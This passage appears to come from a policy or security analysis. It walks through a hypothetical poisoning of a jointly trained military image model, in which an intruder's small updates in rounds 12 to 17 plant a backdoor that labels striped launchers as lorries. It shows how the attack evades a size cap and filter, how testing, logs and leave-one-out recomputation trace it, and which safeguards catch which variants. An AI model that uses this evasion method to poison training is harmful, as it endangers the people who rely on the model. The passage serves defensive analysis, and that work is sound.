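The intruder could try to replace the model by sending one update multiplied many times over, but the cap would shrink it and the log would record that D had sent an unusually large update. Instead, in rounds 12 to 17, the intruder sends updates of normal size that each move the model slightly towards the wrong answer. The honest countries' updates already differ from one another because the countries have different cameras and adversaries, so the filter accepts D's updates too.

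If D's computers had to sign a record of how they trained, the allies could catch the intruder's update in round 12, because no agreed program would have produced it. If the allies lack the hardware for this, or some members refuse to rely on a foreign chip maker, training finishes normally. A, B and C then run acceptance tests on their own images, none of which shows a striped launcher, and accept the model because it gets 97% of the images right.

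E borders the adversary and has 40 photographs of striped launchers, which it kept out of training to use as a test. The model labels 31 of them as lorries, while E's own national model gets only 4 wrong. E rejects the model. It then runs the same photographs through the saved version from each round, without showing them to anyone:

| Version | Striped launchers that the model gets wrong (out of 40) |
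|---|---|
| Round 11 | 5 |
| Round 14 | 17 |
| Round 17 | 30 |
| Round 20 | 31 |

The trouble began after round 11, but these results do not show which country caused it. Four members agree to open the stored updates, and the coordinator recalculates rounds 12 to 17 five times, leaving out a different country each time. The number of errors falls to 7 without D, but leaving out any other country makes little difference. The allies could not have left out one country at a time if they had used secure aggregation and stored only the totals.

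The result still doesn't prove sabotage, because D might have real civilian lorries with white stripes and have labelled them correctly. A cleared investigator has to visit D, where she finds the altered training program. The allies go back to the version from round 11, lose nine rounds of work and carry on without D for now.

Small changes to the story would defeat some of the rules:

| Rule | The intruder alters D's updates | The intruder changes D's labels before D publishes its hash | The intruder only copies the shared model |
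|---|---|---|---|
| Admission check | Misses an intruder who arrives later | Catches it only if inspectors look at the labels | Misses an intruder who arrives later |
| Evidence of data origin | Misses it | May help if the original labels survive elsewhere | Misses it |
| Signed record of training | Catches it unless the intruder can forge the record | Misses it | Misses it |
| Private acceptance tests | Catch it if somebody has striped launchers | Catch it if somebody has striped launchers | Miss it |
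| Log and rollback | Help to trace and undo it | Help to trace it, but there may be no clean version | No help |
| Limits on use | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm | No help |

If country E had no photographs of striped launchers, all five countries would accept the model. They would then be protected only by a limit on its use, such as a rule that an analyst must look at anything the model labels a lorry near a suspected launch site.

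Rollback also can't undo the theft. The intruder has had every version of the model since round 12, so the adversary can test camouflage on its own copy until it finds a pattern that works. The allies may need to retrain the model with new examples even after removing the backdoor.

D is a victim of the attack. If the agreement expelled any member that sent a poisoned update, D's officials would have had good reason to keep quiet had they discovered the intruder in round 13. Under a better rule, the other members would suspend a member that promptly reported a breach, help it clean up its systems and then let it back in. They would expel only a government that planned the attack or hid it.
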